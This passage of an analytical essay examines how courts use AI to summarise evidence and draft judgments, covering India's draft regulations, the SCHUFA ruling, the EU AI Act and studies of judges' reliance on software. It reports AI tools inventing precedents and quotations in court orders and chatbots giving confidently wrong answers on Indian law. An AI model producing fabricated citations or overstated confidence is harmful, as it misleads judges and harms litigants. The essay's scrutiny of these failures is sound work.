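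Both studies asked people to imagine a case. Someone who has actually lost a home, or waited ten years for any ruling, may react differently. A clear explanation could also lead people to trust a tool that regularly leaves out important testimony, so a court should not use survey results as evidence that its software is safe.

### Systems that draft or decide

In real systems, a person usually reviews the software's work before a ruling is final. The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside court, introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes in November 2025. The software assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews. According to *All rise for JudgeGPT* (Feiner, 2026), the association's head, former Michigan chief justice Bridget McCormack, used to review complaints that lower courts had overlooked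 key evidence.

An article republished by Stuff, a South African technology site, describes three public systems. Estonia has a semi-automated procedure for money claims of up to €7,000, sometimes called a robot judge, though the country's justice ministry denied in 2022 that it was developing one. A court in Frankfurt tested Frauke, which offers standard passages for air passenger claims after the judge has ruled. Taiwan's pilot went further, producing a complete draft, including the verdict, for drink-driving cases and for people accused of helping with fraud.

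Some writers also propose letting AI decide cases by itself. The legal commentator David Lat would have let a "judge-bot" rule on his own traffic ticket, and in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* he suggests trying this in minor cases if everyone agrees. Posner and Saran imagine AI deciding some low-stakes disputes, subject to review by a human judge.

| System or proposal | Do the parties consent? | Who issues the decision? |
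|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association | Yes, both must opt in | Human arbitrator |
| Estonian money claims | Not beforehand, but the debtor can object | Court official |
| Frauke, Frankfurt | No consent step reported | Judge |
| Taiwanese draft rulings | No consent step reported | Judge |
| Lat's traffic court | Yes, all parties | The AI system |
| Posner and Saran's low-stakes cases | Not specified | The AI system, with human review |

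A judge gives the final approval with both Frauke and the Taiwanese tool. In Frankfurt the judge decides the case before the software helps with the writing, whereas in Taiwan the judge starts with a drafted verdict in a criminal case and may be inclined to accept it. *AI-Judicial Simulation* (Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, 2026) calls AI-assisted drafting of opinions the "simulated judgments" model, in which the judge is supposed to keep control of the reasoning and responsibility for the result.

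### Which cases could AI decide first?

Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, has suggested using AI first for "broadly mechanical decisions", such as the amount of a pension or lost earnings. The article on Stuff argues that calling a case simple is itself a human judgment, and warns of a two-tier system in which some people get a judge and others get a machine. That risk is real, and poorer people would probably bear most of it, since low-value claims matter most to them. But some of them currently get no decision at all, and a machine's ruling with a real right of appeal could be better than that.

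Robert Buckland, a former British justice secretary, expects more and more people to consent to automated decisions because they are cheap and fast. In *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (2025), he argues that state courts should remain the gold standard, especially for crime, arrangements for children and disputes about reputation. In most of these cases, a wrong decision is hard to undo or the judge has to make a moral assessment.

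An appeal to a human judge would answer several of the objections to AI rulings, but only if enough of the people who wrongly lost use it. Suppose software decides 1,000 small claims and gets 50 wrong. Of the 50 people who wrongly lost, 40 appeal, as do 200 people who deserved to lose, and the judge decides nine in ten appeals correctly. The judge then corrects 36 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 34. If only 20 of the wronged people appeal, along with the same 200 others, the judge corrects 18 mistakes and still makes 20, so the number rises to 52.

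Huq has this worry about human review, and he expects wealth and education to influence who appeals. A court could reduce the problem by making appeals free and simple, explaining each ruling in the losing party's language, and having a judge check a random sample of cases that nobody appealed.

Consent is hard to arrange. The Chennai shopkeeper might accept an AI ruling next week because the alternative is a judge in ten years, which leaves her little real choice. The wholesaler keeps her money for as long as the case lasts, and so has good reason to refuse. If both sides must agree, they will probably choose AI rulings mainly when both want a quick answer, as a builder and a supplier might if they still have a project to finish together.

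## When has the judge, and not the AI, made the decision?

A builder and a supplier who agree to an AI ruling know what decided their dispute, but the Chennai shopkeeper may not. Suppose software reads her file and drafts a judgment dismissing her claim, and a judge with sixty other matters that day reads the draft for four minutes and signs it. Nobody outside the judge's chambers can tell how much of the judgment the judge decided.

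### What "alone or solely" leaves out

The Draft Regulations appear to forbid this. Regulation 4 keeps AI "strictly subservient" to human judgment, confines it to an assistive role and gives judges the final say on law, fact and justice. But a party can use the Regulations' own remedies only for a breach of Regulation 20, so its wording matters more. Regulation 20(1)(b) bars a court from reaching an outcome through "Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" or "solely" on the basis of AI-generated material. The judge in Chennai could reply that the software did not act alone, because a judge read its draft and agreed with it.

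In Regulation 3(1)(j), the Supreme Court of India defines algorithmic decision-making very broadly, as using outputs "in whole or in part" to "inform, recommend, or arrive at" a decision. This definition covers even a judge who finds a precedent with an AI search tool. Its breadth has little effect, though, because the ban applies only when algorithmic decision-making is used "alone".

Regulation 20(1)(c) forbids AI to adjudicate or sentence without a human-in-the-loop, treats any output on those questions as advisory and requires "independent judicial evaluation" of it. A judge who only skims an AI draft has arguably not evaluated it independently. But Regulation 3(1)(zb), which defines the human-in-the-loop, requires only human review, supervision and verification, with a person making the final decision. It doesn't specify whether the reviewer must look at the evidence or may look only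 at the output. Mishra and colleagues argue that the draft regulations should not treat a human-in-the-loop as a sufficient safeguard, because they expect reviewers to accept outputs by default and serve mainly to legitimise them.

Regulation 8(3) loosens the duty further. Courts must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but the responsible officer can skip verification by recording reasons in writing. A separate exemption covers certified administrative tools, so this one presumably extends to work on the merits. The exemption probably can't excuse a judge from evaluating a draft judgment, because no authority can relax Regulation 20. A summary of testimony is different because it isn't a decision. A judge could record that the day's list was too long to allow checking and rely on a summary that leaves out the lorry driver's remark. The draft sets no standard for these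 reasons, although it requires restrictions on AI to be reasonable.

Under Regulation 8(1), the officer who used the tool is solely accountable for the decision and cannot blame a hallucination or an opaque system for a "palpably incorrect, illegal, or harmful" result. The shopkeeper therefore knows whom to blame once a mistake comes to light, but she still doesn't know whether the judge made the decision, because a judge can be fully accountable for a ruling he or she barely read.

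### The SCHUFA ruling

European Union law had a similar gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only provided information and the lender had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

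The court was worried that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant a proper explanation. The lender could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not have made the decision. The shopkeeper could face the same problem, because the judge who signed the judgment in her case doesn't know why the software omitted the remark, and the supplier, which might be able to find out, is not a judge.

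*SCHUFA* does not bind Indian courts, and it concerned a credit score produced by a company, which is very different from a judgment. It also leaves open how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score to be relying on it "strongly". The case was easy because, as the referring German court described it, a low score almost always led to a refusal. A judge who departs from the software's draft one time in five would be a harder case. Treating every such draft as an automated decision would go too far, since judges have always been influenced by good arguments, including those in a clerk's memo.

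Still, the ruling's test is better than the Indian draft's because it depends on how much the person relied on the output, while "alone or solely" mostly requires that a person was there. One way to apply the ruling's test is to ask whether the judge would also have signed a software draft in the shopkeeper's favour after the same four minutes. If so, the software chose the winner. Nobody can rerun a single case this way, but researchers can approximate this across many cases.

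### What judges ask AI to do

Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported that more than 60% of 112 US federal judges in a Northwestern University survey had used an AI tool at least once in their judicial work. About 22% used one daily or weekly, and 38% had never used one, according to PYMNTS. The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* lists reviewing documents, legal research and drafting or editing among the uses. With so few respondents, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, even if the judges who answered were typical. Judges interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply.

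Judges' use of AI can spread quickly without any official tool. Mehmood and colleagues found that only about a quarter of judges in the Pakistani trial of the chatbot JudgeGPT were familiar with language models at the start. By the follow-up survey, 55% of the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, called themselves frequent users of generative AI. Many judges first use AI for work unrelated to their cases. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Beyond the Anecdotes* describes judges who started with presentations and teaching materials, where a mistake does little harm.

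Surveys like these can't show whether a judge made the decision or deferred to the AI. Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, a co-author of the Northwestern study, sometimes uses AI to draft a ruling in an area he knows well, but only after he has decided the outcome. A judge who asked the AI who should win and then had it write the reasons could tick the same box for "drafting".

Mehmood and colleagues sorted judges' prompts in the JudgeGPT chat logs by the role the judge gave the chatbot. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked it to explain law, procedure or legal concepts. In about a fifth, they asked it to write, edit or format something after they had apparently settled the substance. In roughly another fifth, they handed over the substance as well, asking the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input from the judge.

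Trained judges each sent about five prompts a week and delegated this kind of work roughly once a week. This is rare compared with the number of cases they decide, but across all the trained judges it adds up to something like 50,000 such prompts in 40 weeks. The logs don't show how judges used the answers. Some may have asked for a decision to test a view they already held, and others may have pasted the answer into an order. The training seems to have helped, because it shifted judges towards deciding for themselves and then asking the chatbot to carry out the decision.

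### Trials with language models

Mehmood and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot made rulings worse. They collected about 4,000 opinions the judges wrote before and after the experiment began, and used a GPT model to pick the better of two opinions by the same judge. The model picked the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges who had the chatbot and training in how to use it, and in 42% for the control group. Two experienced Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choice 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73%).

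This is mildly reassuring about the writing but less informative about the decisions. The comparison measured how clearly an opinion presented the relevant facts, and an opinion can do that well while omitting a fact the reader doesn't know about. Language models may also rate prose more highly when language models helped to write it. Testing the decisions would require cases with known right answers.

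In the Los Angeles experiment on default judgments, three research assistants independently checked each debt case against seven legal requirements, and their majority view served as the right answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports that the researchers then gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and twelve cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. They randomly chose which students saw the AI assistant's recommendations. Students who saw them were right 5.3 percentage points more often, averaged across the seven requirements, and took 26% less time.

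The table compares how often the students and the assistant were right, separately and together, on five of the requirements.

| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last payment date is proved and within the time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt is proved | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address is proved | 85% | 89% | 92% |
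| Every owner of the debt is identified | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Creditor asks for no more than the complaint did | 90% | 93% | 91% |

If the students had accepted every recommendation, they would have been exactly as accurate as the assistant. On six of the seven requirements they did slightly better, which suggests that they were still thinking, although the differences are too small to be sure. On the last requirement in the table they did slightly worse, so they must have rejected some good advice or failed to act on it. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They also accepted a few that students without the assistant avoided, but they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from those mistakes.

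The conditions made human review unusually easy. The assistant answered narrow questions, such as the date of the last payment, and its quotations let a student check each answer in seconds. Court attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes per case instead of ten. A tired reviewer with less time might accept more errors.

But the humans in that court were not careful reviewers before AI. In one sample from the audit of its past judgments, the court had granted all 92 requests, including six it should have rejected. A signature can also be a formality when the paperwork comes from a debt collector. To find out whether AI has weakened human review, one has to measure how good the review was without it.

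The form of the output also matters. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes an earlier experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. When AI highlighted passages, they finished 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. This was a single experiment, but the result makes sense, because readers go to the source to see the highlights but may skip it if they have a summary. A court that wants its judges to keep deciding should probably prefer tools that point to evidence.

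### A bail score in Wisconsin

The best-known trial in a working court is older and tested a simpler tool. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges at a first hearing choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a person without a deposit. The Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. India's draft would ban this tool as risk scoring. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 cases in which whether the judge saw the recommendation was decided at random.

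The judge made the recommended choice in 69.9% of cases without seeing the recommendation and in 75.5% when shown it. This suggests that the judge switched to the recommended choice in about one case in eighteen because of the recommendation, and the judge still departed from it in nearly a quarter of cases. The judge's decisions became no more accurate at distinguishing people who would go on to miss court or offend from those who would not.

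An agreement rate of 75% overstates the judge's reliance on the tool, because the judge would have made most of those choices anyway. Only a comparison with cases where the judge did not see the recommendation shows how much the tool changed the decisions. That comparison could still miss some influence, because the same judge handled both kinds of case and may have learned the score's logic from the cases where it was visible.

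The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), had also found little overall effect on decisions. But it found hints that the score made the judge more lenient towards women, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. Ben-Michael and colleagues later asked Llama 3, an open language model, to decide the same cases from the same inputs. Like the score, Llama 3 would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. Both analyses used interim data, so the final results could differ.

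Other studies of risk scores mostly agree with the Dane County result. *Man and Machine* reports that people in one laboratory experiment changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In Virginia, the influence of algorithmic recommendations on sentencing faded over time, whereas it would have grown if judges were becoming more dependent on them. The review concludes that the available evidence does not suggest judges rely on these tools too much. It adds that high-quality studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

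### Automation bias and anchoring

Two biases could still lead a judge to defer to the AI. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough independently. The Los Angeles students showed a little of it when they accepted wrong recommendations where other students got the answer right. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or position one sees, whether or not one trusts its source.

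Judges are prone to anchoring. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) recalls an experiment in which rigged dice shifted sentences on identical facts. In that 2006 experiment, by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, German legal professionals threw the dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who threw a high number gave about eight months on average, and those who threw a low one about five. Thomson Reuters' *invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges with a similar result. Judges who first ruled on a meritless motion claiming that an injury case was worth less than $75,000 awarded about $882,000 on average, compared with $1.25 million among those who had not seen the motion.

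If a dice roll can add months to a sentence, a number from court-approved software could well do the same. But the Wisconsin judge resisted such advice fairly well. That judge had a view of the case, made the same kind of choice every day and could freely reject a recommendation.

A drafted judgment is harder to reject than a risk score. Signing it takes minutes, while writing another may take a day, so even a judge who doesn't especially trust software has a reason to accept the draft. The risk-score studies therefore probably understate how much judges would rely on drafts. But a draft, unlike a score, contains reasons and citations that a judge can check. Whether these reasons help depends on their kind. Earlier research cited in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* found that free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice, while evidence they could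 verify made them less likely to.

The claim that judges would rubber-stamp AI judgments remains a plausible inference, because the Pakistani, Californian and Wisconsin trials did not test it directly. A direct test would give some judges a complete AI draft and others only the file.

Overriding the algorithm can make a decision better or worse. *Man and Machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they noticed relevant facts that it did not use. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct. In Virginia, when judges departed from the algorithm's recommendation, Black people tended to get longer sentences. Human primacy, as a legal principle, protects a judge's own decision even when it is unfair.

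### Invented precedents in court orders

In August 2025 a junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, rejected objections to an official's report on a disputed property. The order cited four precedents, none of which existed. The judge explained that they had used an AI tool for the first time and that the citations had seemed genuine. In January 2026 the state's High Court upheld the order because it thought the judge had applied correct legal principles to the facts.

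The Supreme Court took a different view the next month. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), a bench led by Justice Narasimha, who also heads the AI Committee, said that relying on fake judgments would amount to misconduct and was not simply an error in decision-making. The court was concerned with how the judge had reached the result, whereas the High Court had asked whether the result was right. The Supreme Court's approach fits human primacy better, because if a correct result were enough, a judge could sign any draft that happened to be right.

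Two US federal judges withdrew orders in 2025 and later acknowledged that staff had used AI in preparing them. An intern in Julien Neals's chambers in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, and a law clerk in Henry Wingate's chambers in Mississippi had used Perplexity to help with a draft. The orders contained errors such as invented quotations, and the Mississippi order named people who had nothing to do with the case. Both judges said that the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review.

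At least two people were involved in these orders, and the mistakes still reached the public. The judges had not used AI themselves, so a rule covering only judges' own use of AI would not have applied to either case. India's draft is better on this point because it covers any AI used in a court process, including by staff.

Lawyers caught these mistakes because anyone can look up a precedent and find that it doesn't exist. A lookup like this wouldn't reveal an omitted line of testimony. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often AI has misled judges, and they probably overrepresent fake citations.

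People seem to become more careful after encountering fabricated citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had encountered such citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Some of the difference may arise because people who check more find more fakes. Courts should not rely on bad experiences to train their judges, because each one harms a litigant.

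### Deciding before seeing the output

The simplest protection against anchoring is for the judge to form a view first, for example by noting the likely outcome and the main reasons before opening the software's draft. Rodriguez does something close to this. If the draft differs from the judge's notes, the judge can compare the two positions rather than just approve the draft.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's output works well for a sentence, a sum of damages or the result of a case. It can't work for a summary meant to spare the judge from reading the file, because the judge would have to read the file to form the view. It also takes time, and the judge may cling to a first impression and ignore a good correction.

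AI could still be useful once the judge has reached a provisional decision. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* suggests software that flags a decision if it departs from the usual pattern in a way that may indicate bias, so that the judge reconsiders before finalising a sentence. The judge would still set the starting point. The models in that study were not ready for this, because their answers varied from run to run and they sometimes refused to answer.

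### Measuring overreliance before approval

Regulation 35 already requires an impact assessment to cover how a tool complies with human-in-the-loop requirements. In the Takshashila Institution's submission, *Comments on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts*, Reddy (2026) says the assessment should also test whether the human can realistically exercise independent judgment. For example, Reddy writes that an officer who must review hundreds of case summaries is "not an effective safeguard".

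An AI Committee could run such a test on closed cases. Suppose 100 judges read the shopkeeper's file. Half get only the record, and the other half also get a summary written to omit the driver's remark. If 10% of the first group and 60% of the second overlook the remark, the summary has caused about half of the second group to miss it. The committee could refuse to approve the tool for testimony until that share was much lower. If it found instead that judges read the full record anyway, the tool would be safer than critics fear but would save less time than its supplier hopes.

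The test would have to copy real working conditions. Judges who know about the planted mistakes will look for them, so some files should contain none. The time limit should match the time judges have on an ordinary day in court.

Reddy also proposes that each system show how confident it is in every output, so that reviewers know which outputs to check more closely. If the confidence is unreliable, reviewers could overlook errors. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tested chatbots on Indian law, including statutes that had changed. Meta AI made high-confidence errors in 31.7% of its answers and rated its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. Perplexity made such errors in 15.0% of its answers and ChatGPT in 6.7%. A committee should allow a confidence display only if the software is wrong more often when it reports low confidence.

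Reddy's demand for active review is easier to support. Before the judge accepts a finding of fact, software could prompt them to open the passage it is based on, with stricter steps for riskier uses. People learn to click through such steps, so the planted-mistake test should include these steps.

### Logging departures from the output

Once a tool is in use, Reddy would have it record how often officers accept or override its output, and have auditors look into anyone who never overrides it. Never overriding is a sensible warning sign, but the override rate is a poor measure of independence. If the software is right in 95 cases out of 100, a careful judge will override it about five times, and a careless judge could match that rate by rejecting five drafts at random.

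The Wisconsin trial suggests a better log. In a random tenth of suitable cases, the judge could record a decision before seeing the output. If judges match the software 70% of the time in those cases and 75% when they see the output first, its influence is modest. If the figures are 70% and 98%, the judges are drawing strongly on it, in *SCHUFA*'s terms, and the court should treat the output as something close to the decision. Courts could then use a measured figure when applying the legal test of reliance, though judges would need some extra time in one case out of ten.

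Logging also carries risks. Judges who know their departures are counted may start to aim for a respectable number, and a chief justice could use the figures to rank them. A log of each judge's choices might also breach the draft's bans on monitoring judges and on compromising the confidentiality of their deliberations. Mishra and colleagues likewise oppose using AI to assess individual judges. Publishing the figures by court and by tool would avoid most of these problems. The figures would still show which software judges no longer question, but they wouldn't identify individual judges who never question it.

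### Telling the parties, and explaining departures

The shopkeeper is better placed than any auditor to notice that a summary has left out the driver's remark, because she knows her case and has a strong reason to check. She can check only if she knows that the summary exists.

Regulation 43 partly addresses this. Courts must inform the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" with case management, document analysis or judicial administration in a way that may affect the proceedings. Drafting a judgment is not on that list. Regulation 43(3) seems to cover it by requiring courts to declare any AI use they initiate, in a form set out in Annexure II. But as Mishra and colleagues point out, the annexures have not been published, so it is unclear whether the form would describe what the software did or only record that the court used AI.

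Mishra and colleagues want the parties to learn that the judge consulted AI, what kind of output it gave and whether the judge followed it. The last disclosure is the most doubtful, because it would expose part of the judge's deliberation and give nearly every losing party a new argument on appeal, either that the judge followed the AI blindly or that the judge ignored it.

A court could get most of the benefit by showing both sides the AI summary before judgment and letting them correct it, while keeping the judge's drafts private. The shopkeeper's lawyer would then point out the missing remark while it could still change the result. Litigants without lawyers would benefit less, particularly if the summary were in a language they read poorly.

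Mishra and colleagues also argue that judges should not have to give reasons merely because they departed from an AI recommendation, and that a judgment should be assessed on its own legal reasoning. They are right, because a judge with sixty matters on the list would accept more drafts if rejecting one meant writing an extra page and accepting one meant writing nothing. This position is in some tension with their own proposal on disclosure, though. Once the shopkeeper knows that the software's recommendation favoured her and the judge ruled against her, she will want to know why, whether or not the rules require an answer.

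Regulation 40 should protect a judge's freedom to disagree with an AI output. Instead, it gives "full discretion to accept, modify, or reject" the output to the nominated officer who supervises the system, and that officer may work in the registry. The drafters could extend the same discretion to the judge hearing the case and add that departing from an output needs no separate explanation. They could also amend Regulation 8(3) so that no judge could skip verifying a summary of evidence because the day's list was long.

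## What rules have other legal systems chosen?

In April 2026, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat issued a policy that requires judges, and anyone else who relies on an AI summary, to read the original document first, however many cases are listed that day. The policy, whose full text TaxGuru reproduces, also bans AI summaries of testimony altogether.

Nearly all court rules on AI require a human to make the decision. They differ more on how willing a court should be to adopt a tool, how much of the work before a decision the judge must do, who approves the tool, and whether anyone has to explain the choice.

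| System | Default towards AI | Reserved to humans | Who approves a tool | What needs explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India's draft | Adopt responsibly unless proved otherwise | Final say on law, fact and outcome | Apex Body or High Court AI Committee | Restrictions, in writing; adoption needs an impact assessment |
| England and Wales | "Cautious but positive" | Outcomes, reasoning, evidence, discretion | Steering group under the lead AI judge | Risks, before adoption |
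| Victoria | Supportive uses allowed | Judicial decision-making | The court | No duty stated |
| Nepal | Introduce in stages | Judgments and other work that needs legal discretion | Not reported | Reliability and bias, before adoption |
| Kerala | Approved tools only, with "extreme caution" | Findings, reliefs, orders, judgments | Kerala High Court or Supreme Court | Each use, in a log |
| Gujarat | Restrictive | Decisions, drafting of orders, sorting and summarising of evidence | Gujarat High Court | Use in research notes, on the record |
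| Canada's Federal Court | No use in judgments before public consultation | Decision-making | The court | Adoption for judgments, through consultation |
| Brazil | Allowed, with duties that rise with risk | Final decision | Each court, under national oversight | Impact of high-risk tools |
| US federal courts | Use and experimentation allowed | Core judicial functions | Each court | No duty stated |

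Only India's draft requires written reasons for refusing an AI tool. Where the other rules require a justification, the people who want the tool must provide it.

### How much of the work belongs to the judge?

The Canadian Judicial Council plainly bars judges from delegating decisions to "a law clerk, administrative assistant, or computer program", according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*. The comparison with a clerk is helpful because judges have long accepted help with research and drafting while still making the decision themselves, but it doesn't settle how much help is too much.

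Legal systems differ on whether judges should use AI for legal research. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) advises judges in England and Wales against doing so. Utah's and Victoria's guidelines allow it, while New Zealand's call for extra care. News Arena India reported that judicial officers in Punjab and Haryana were told, on the Chief Justice's instructions, not to use AI tools for research or for writing judgments. A judge of the same High Court had consulted ChatGPT about bail three years earlier.

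Some of this disagreement is about software rather than judging. The Victorian Law Reform Commission points out that much of the commentary concerns public chatbots, not closed tools built by a court or legal publisher. The commission advised Victoria's courts not to list permitted tasks because the technology changes so quickly. The Supreme Court of Victoria still listed some in its guidelines of May 2026, including finding case materials, producing chronologies and proofreading. A list is easier for a busy judge to follow than a principle, and the court intends to review its list as the technology and its experience change.

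Bans on using AI to edit judgments are harder to defend. New South Wales forbids judges to use generative AI even to proofread a draft judgment. The ban on AI decision-making that the Victorian Law Reform Commission proposed might also rule out assistants that check and comment on drafts. Sir Colin Birss does something similar when he has Copilot look for inconsistencies in his drafts. If the aim is to keep the decision human, a ban at this stage seems misplaced, because a judge with a finished draft has already decided. Confidentiality is a better reason for the New South Wales rule, which keeps every part of a draft judgment out of generative AI programs.

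England has two official positions that do not quite match. The judiciary's position statement, which Birss issued in October 2026, prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Four months earlier, HMCTS, the government agency that runs the courts, wrote in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) that it expects AI may one day assist with "certain aspects of judicial decision-making", as long as a judge makes the final determination. The two positions are compatible only if courts can distinguish helping with a decision from displacing the reasoning behind it, which is difficult because a summary that leaves out a witness's remark does some of each.

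If the Chennai shopkeeper's case came before each of these courts, they would treat an AI summary of the lorry driver's testimony differently. A judge in Victoria could have an approved tool summarise the testimony but would still have to read or listen to it. A judge in Kerala could probably use an approved tool too, since the state's policy allows such tools to summarise case records. In England, whether a judge could use one would depend on the steering group, which can draw on summarisation pilots. A judge in Gujarat who had AI summarise the testimony would be committing misconduct.

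### Who lets a tool in?

In England, a central steering group under the lead AI judge must assess the legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before any new AI product or use can go ahead. Rose (2026) reported in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that approved tools must keep their data in the UK, protect it to the standard a large organisation would expect, and have no access to the web. The judiciary's pilots also tested how reliable the tools were and how much human checking they needed. Those are the right things to test, and publishing the results for each tool would let litigants use them.

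Victoria's guidelines make approval depend on protecting confidentiality and reducing other risks, and don't mention benefits. The state's courts are writing a fuller framework. In the meantime, their working rule, drawn from pilots, is to avoid tasks that take a lot of checking, according to a speech by Chief Justice Richard Niall published by the Supreme Court of Victoria (2026). The court prefers tasks that don't need complete accuracy, or whose output helps a person to check it. It has found AI useful for finding a known passage in a file again, but not as a substitute for reading the file. This is consistent with the experiment in which highlighted passages saved law students time and summaries did not.

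In the United States, each federal court largely sets its own rules on AI. In July 2025, the courts' Administrative Office issued interim guidance that allows judges and staff to use and experiment with AI, warns them not to delegate core judicial functions to it, and recommends that they verify everything it produces. The guidance also encourages courts to write their own policies, so litigants in neighbouring districts may get different protection.

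California's state courts must either prohibit generative AI or adopt a policy on its use by staff and by judges outside their adjudicative work, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. A court therefore cannot start using a tool by default just because it came with the computers. A separate standard covers adjudicative work.

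Canada's Federal Court has promised not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public. India's draft gives litigants and their lawyers no chance to comment before an AI Committee approves a tool. Consultation lets the people who would be harmed if software omitted testimony ask whether anyone has tested for such omissions, though it won't show whether they occur.

### Why the EU treats legal research as high-risk

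The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to how an AI system is used. It classes as high-risk any system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. The Act permits these systems, but the supplier must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical records and meet accuracy standards, and the court has duties of its own.

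Research tools can belong in this category even though research is preparatory. The legislators were concerned about bias, error and opacity in tools that can affect a fair trial, and research tools can have all three. A judge who relies on the software cannot apply a precedent it leaves out, and the judgment will not reveal the omission.

The high-risk category excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments, communication between staff, and administrative tasks. A listed tool is also exempt from the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or only prepares for an assessment. Proofreading a finished judgment would probably qualify. The exemption covers only tools that do not materially influence the outcome, so summarising software may not qualify,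 even if its supplier calls it preparatory, because a summary that omits a remark can influence the outcome. Tools that profile people never qualify.

The supplier makes this assessment and must document it, so the party that wants fewer safeguards has to justify its position. Regulation 16 of India's draft instead requires a justification from the party that wants more safeguards. The weakness of the EU's arrangement is that the supplier profits from the justification it writes.

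The AI Act is more specific than the Indian draft about human oversight. The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A reviewer with four minutes and no training might satisfy the Indian draft's definition of human-in-the-loop, but the AI Act would require training. It is less certain whether the Act would require more time, because it requires "necessary support" for overseers without setting a minimum.

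Public bodies, including courts, must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm might follow and how people will oversee the system, which amounts to a written explanation for adopting it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI systems used in courts. Until then, European courts can use research and summarising tools without meeting these duties, but must still follow national rules and data protection law, including the limit on automated decisions at issue in *SCHUFA*.

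Brazil also grades tools by risk but sets a different boundary between low and high risk. Resolution 615, which its National Council of Justice adopted in March 2025, treats software that drafts supporting text for a judge as low-risk if the judge gives the instructions and settles the final version. Software that weighs evidence or assesses how the law applies to the facts is high-risk and needs an impact assessment. The resolution also prohibits systems that predict reoffending as a basis for judicial decisions, a rule similar to India's ban on risk scoring.

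The same drafting tool can fall into either of Brazil's two classes, depending on how a judge uses it. If the judge has decided a delivery dispute in the wholesaler's favour and asks for three paragraphs on the relevant law, the tool has only written up the decision. If the judge asks for a judgment and signs what comes back, the tool has applied the law to the facts. Brazil's classification fits how judges use these tools better than the EU's broad category does, but a supplier or a committee has to classify the software before knowing how a judge will use it.

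### User control and telling the parties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, addressed the judge's freedom to disagree with AI before language models were common. Its Commission for the Efficiency of Justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018, with five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and "under user control".

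User control protects both judges and parties. A judge should be able to review the decisions and data behind a result at any time, and should not be bound by that result when the particular case calls for something else. A party should be told in plain language whether a proposed solution is binding, and should know if AI has processed the case before or during the proceedings. The party should also be able to object and have a court hear the case directly.

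That right to object goes further than notice, because it would let the shopkeeper insist on a judge who works from the file. But the charter is not binding, and the right would be of little use if the shopkeeper had to wait ten years for a hearing without AI. Courts would have to offer both routes at a similar speed, which would be difficult if AI does save time.

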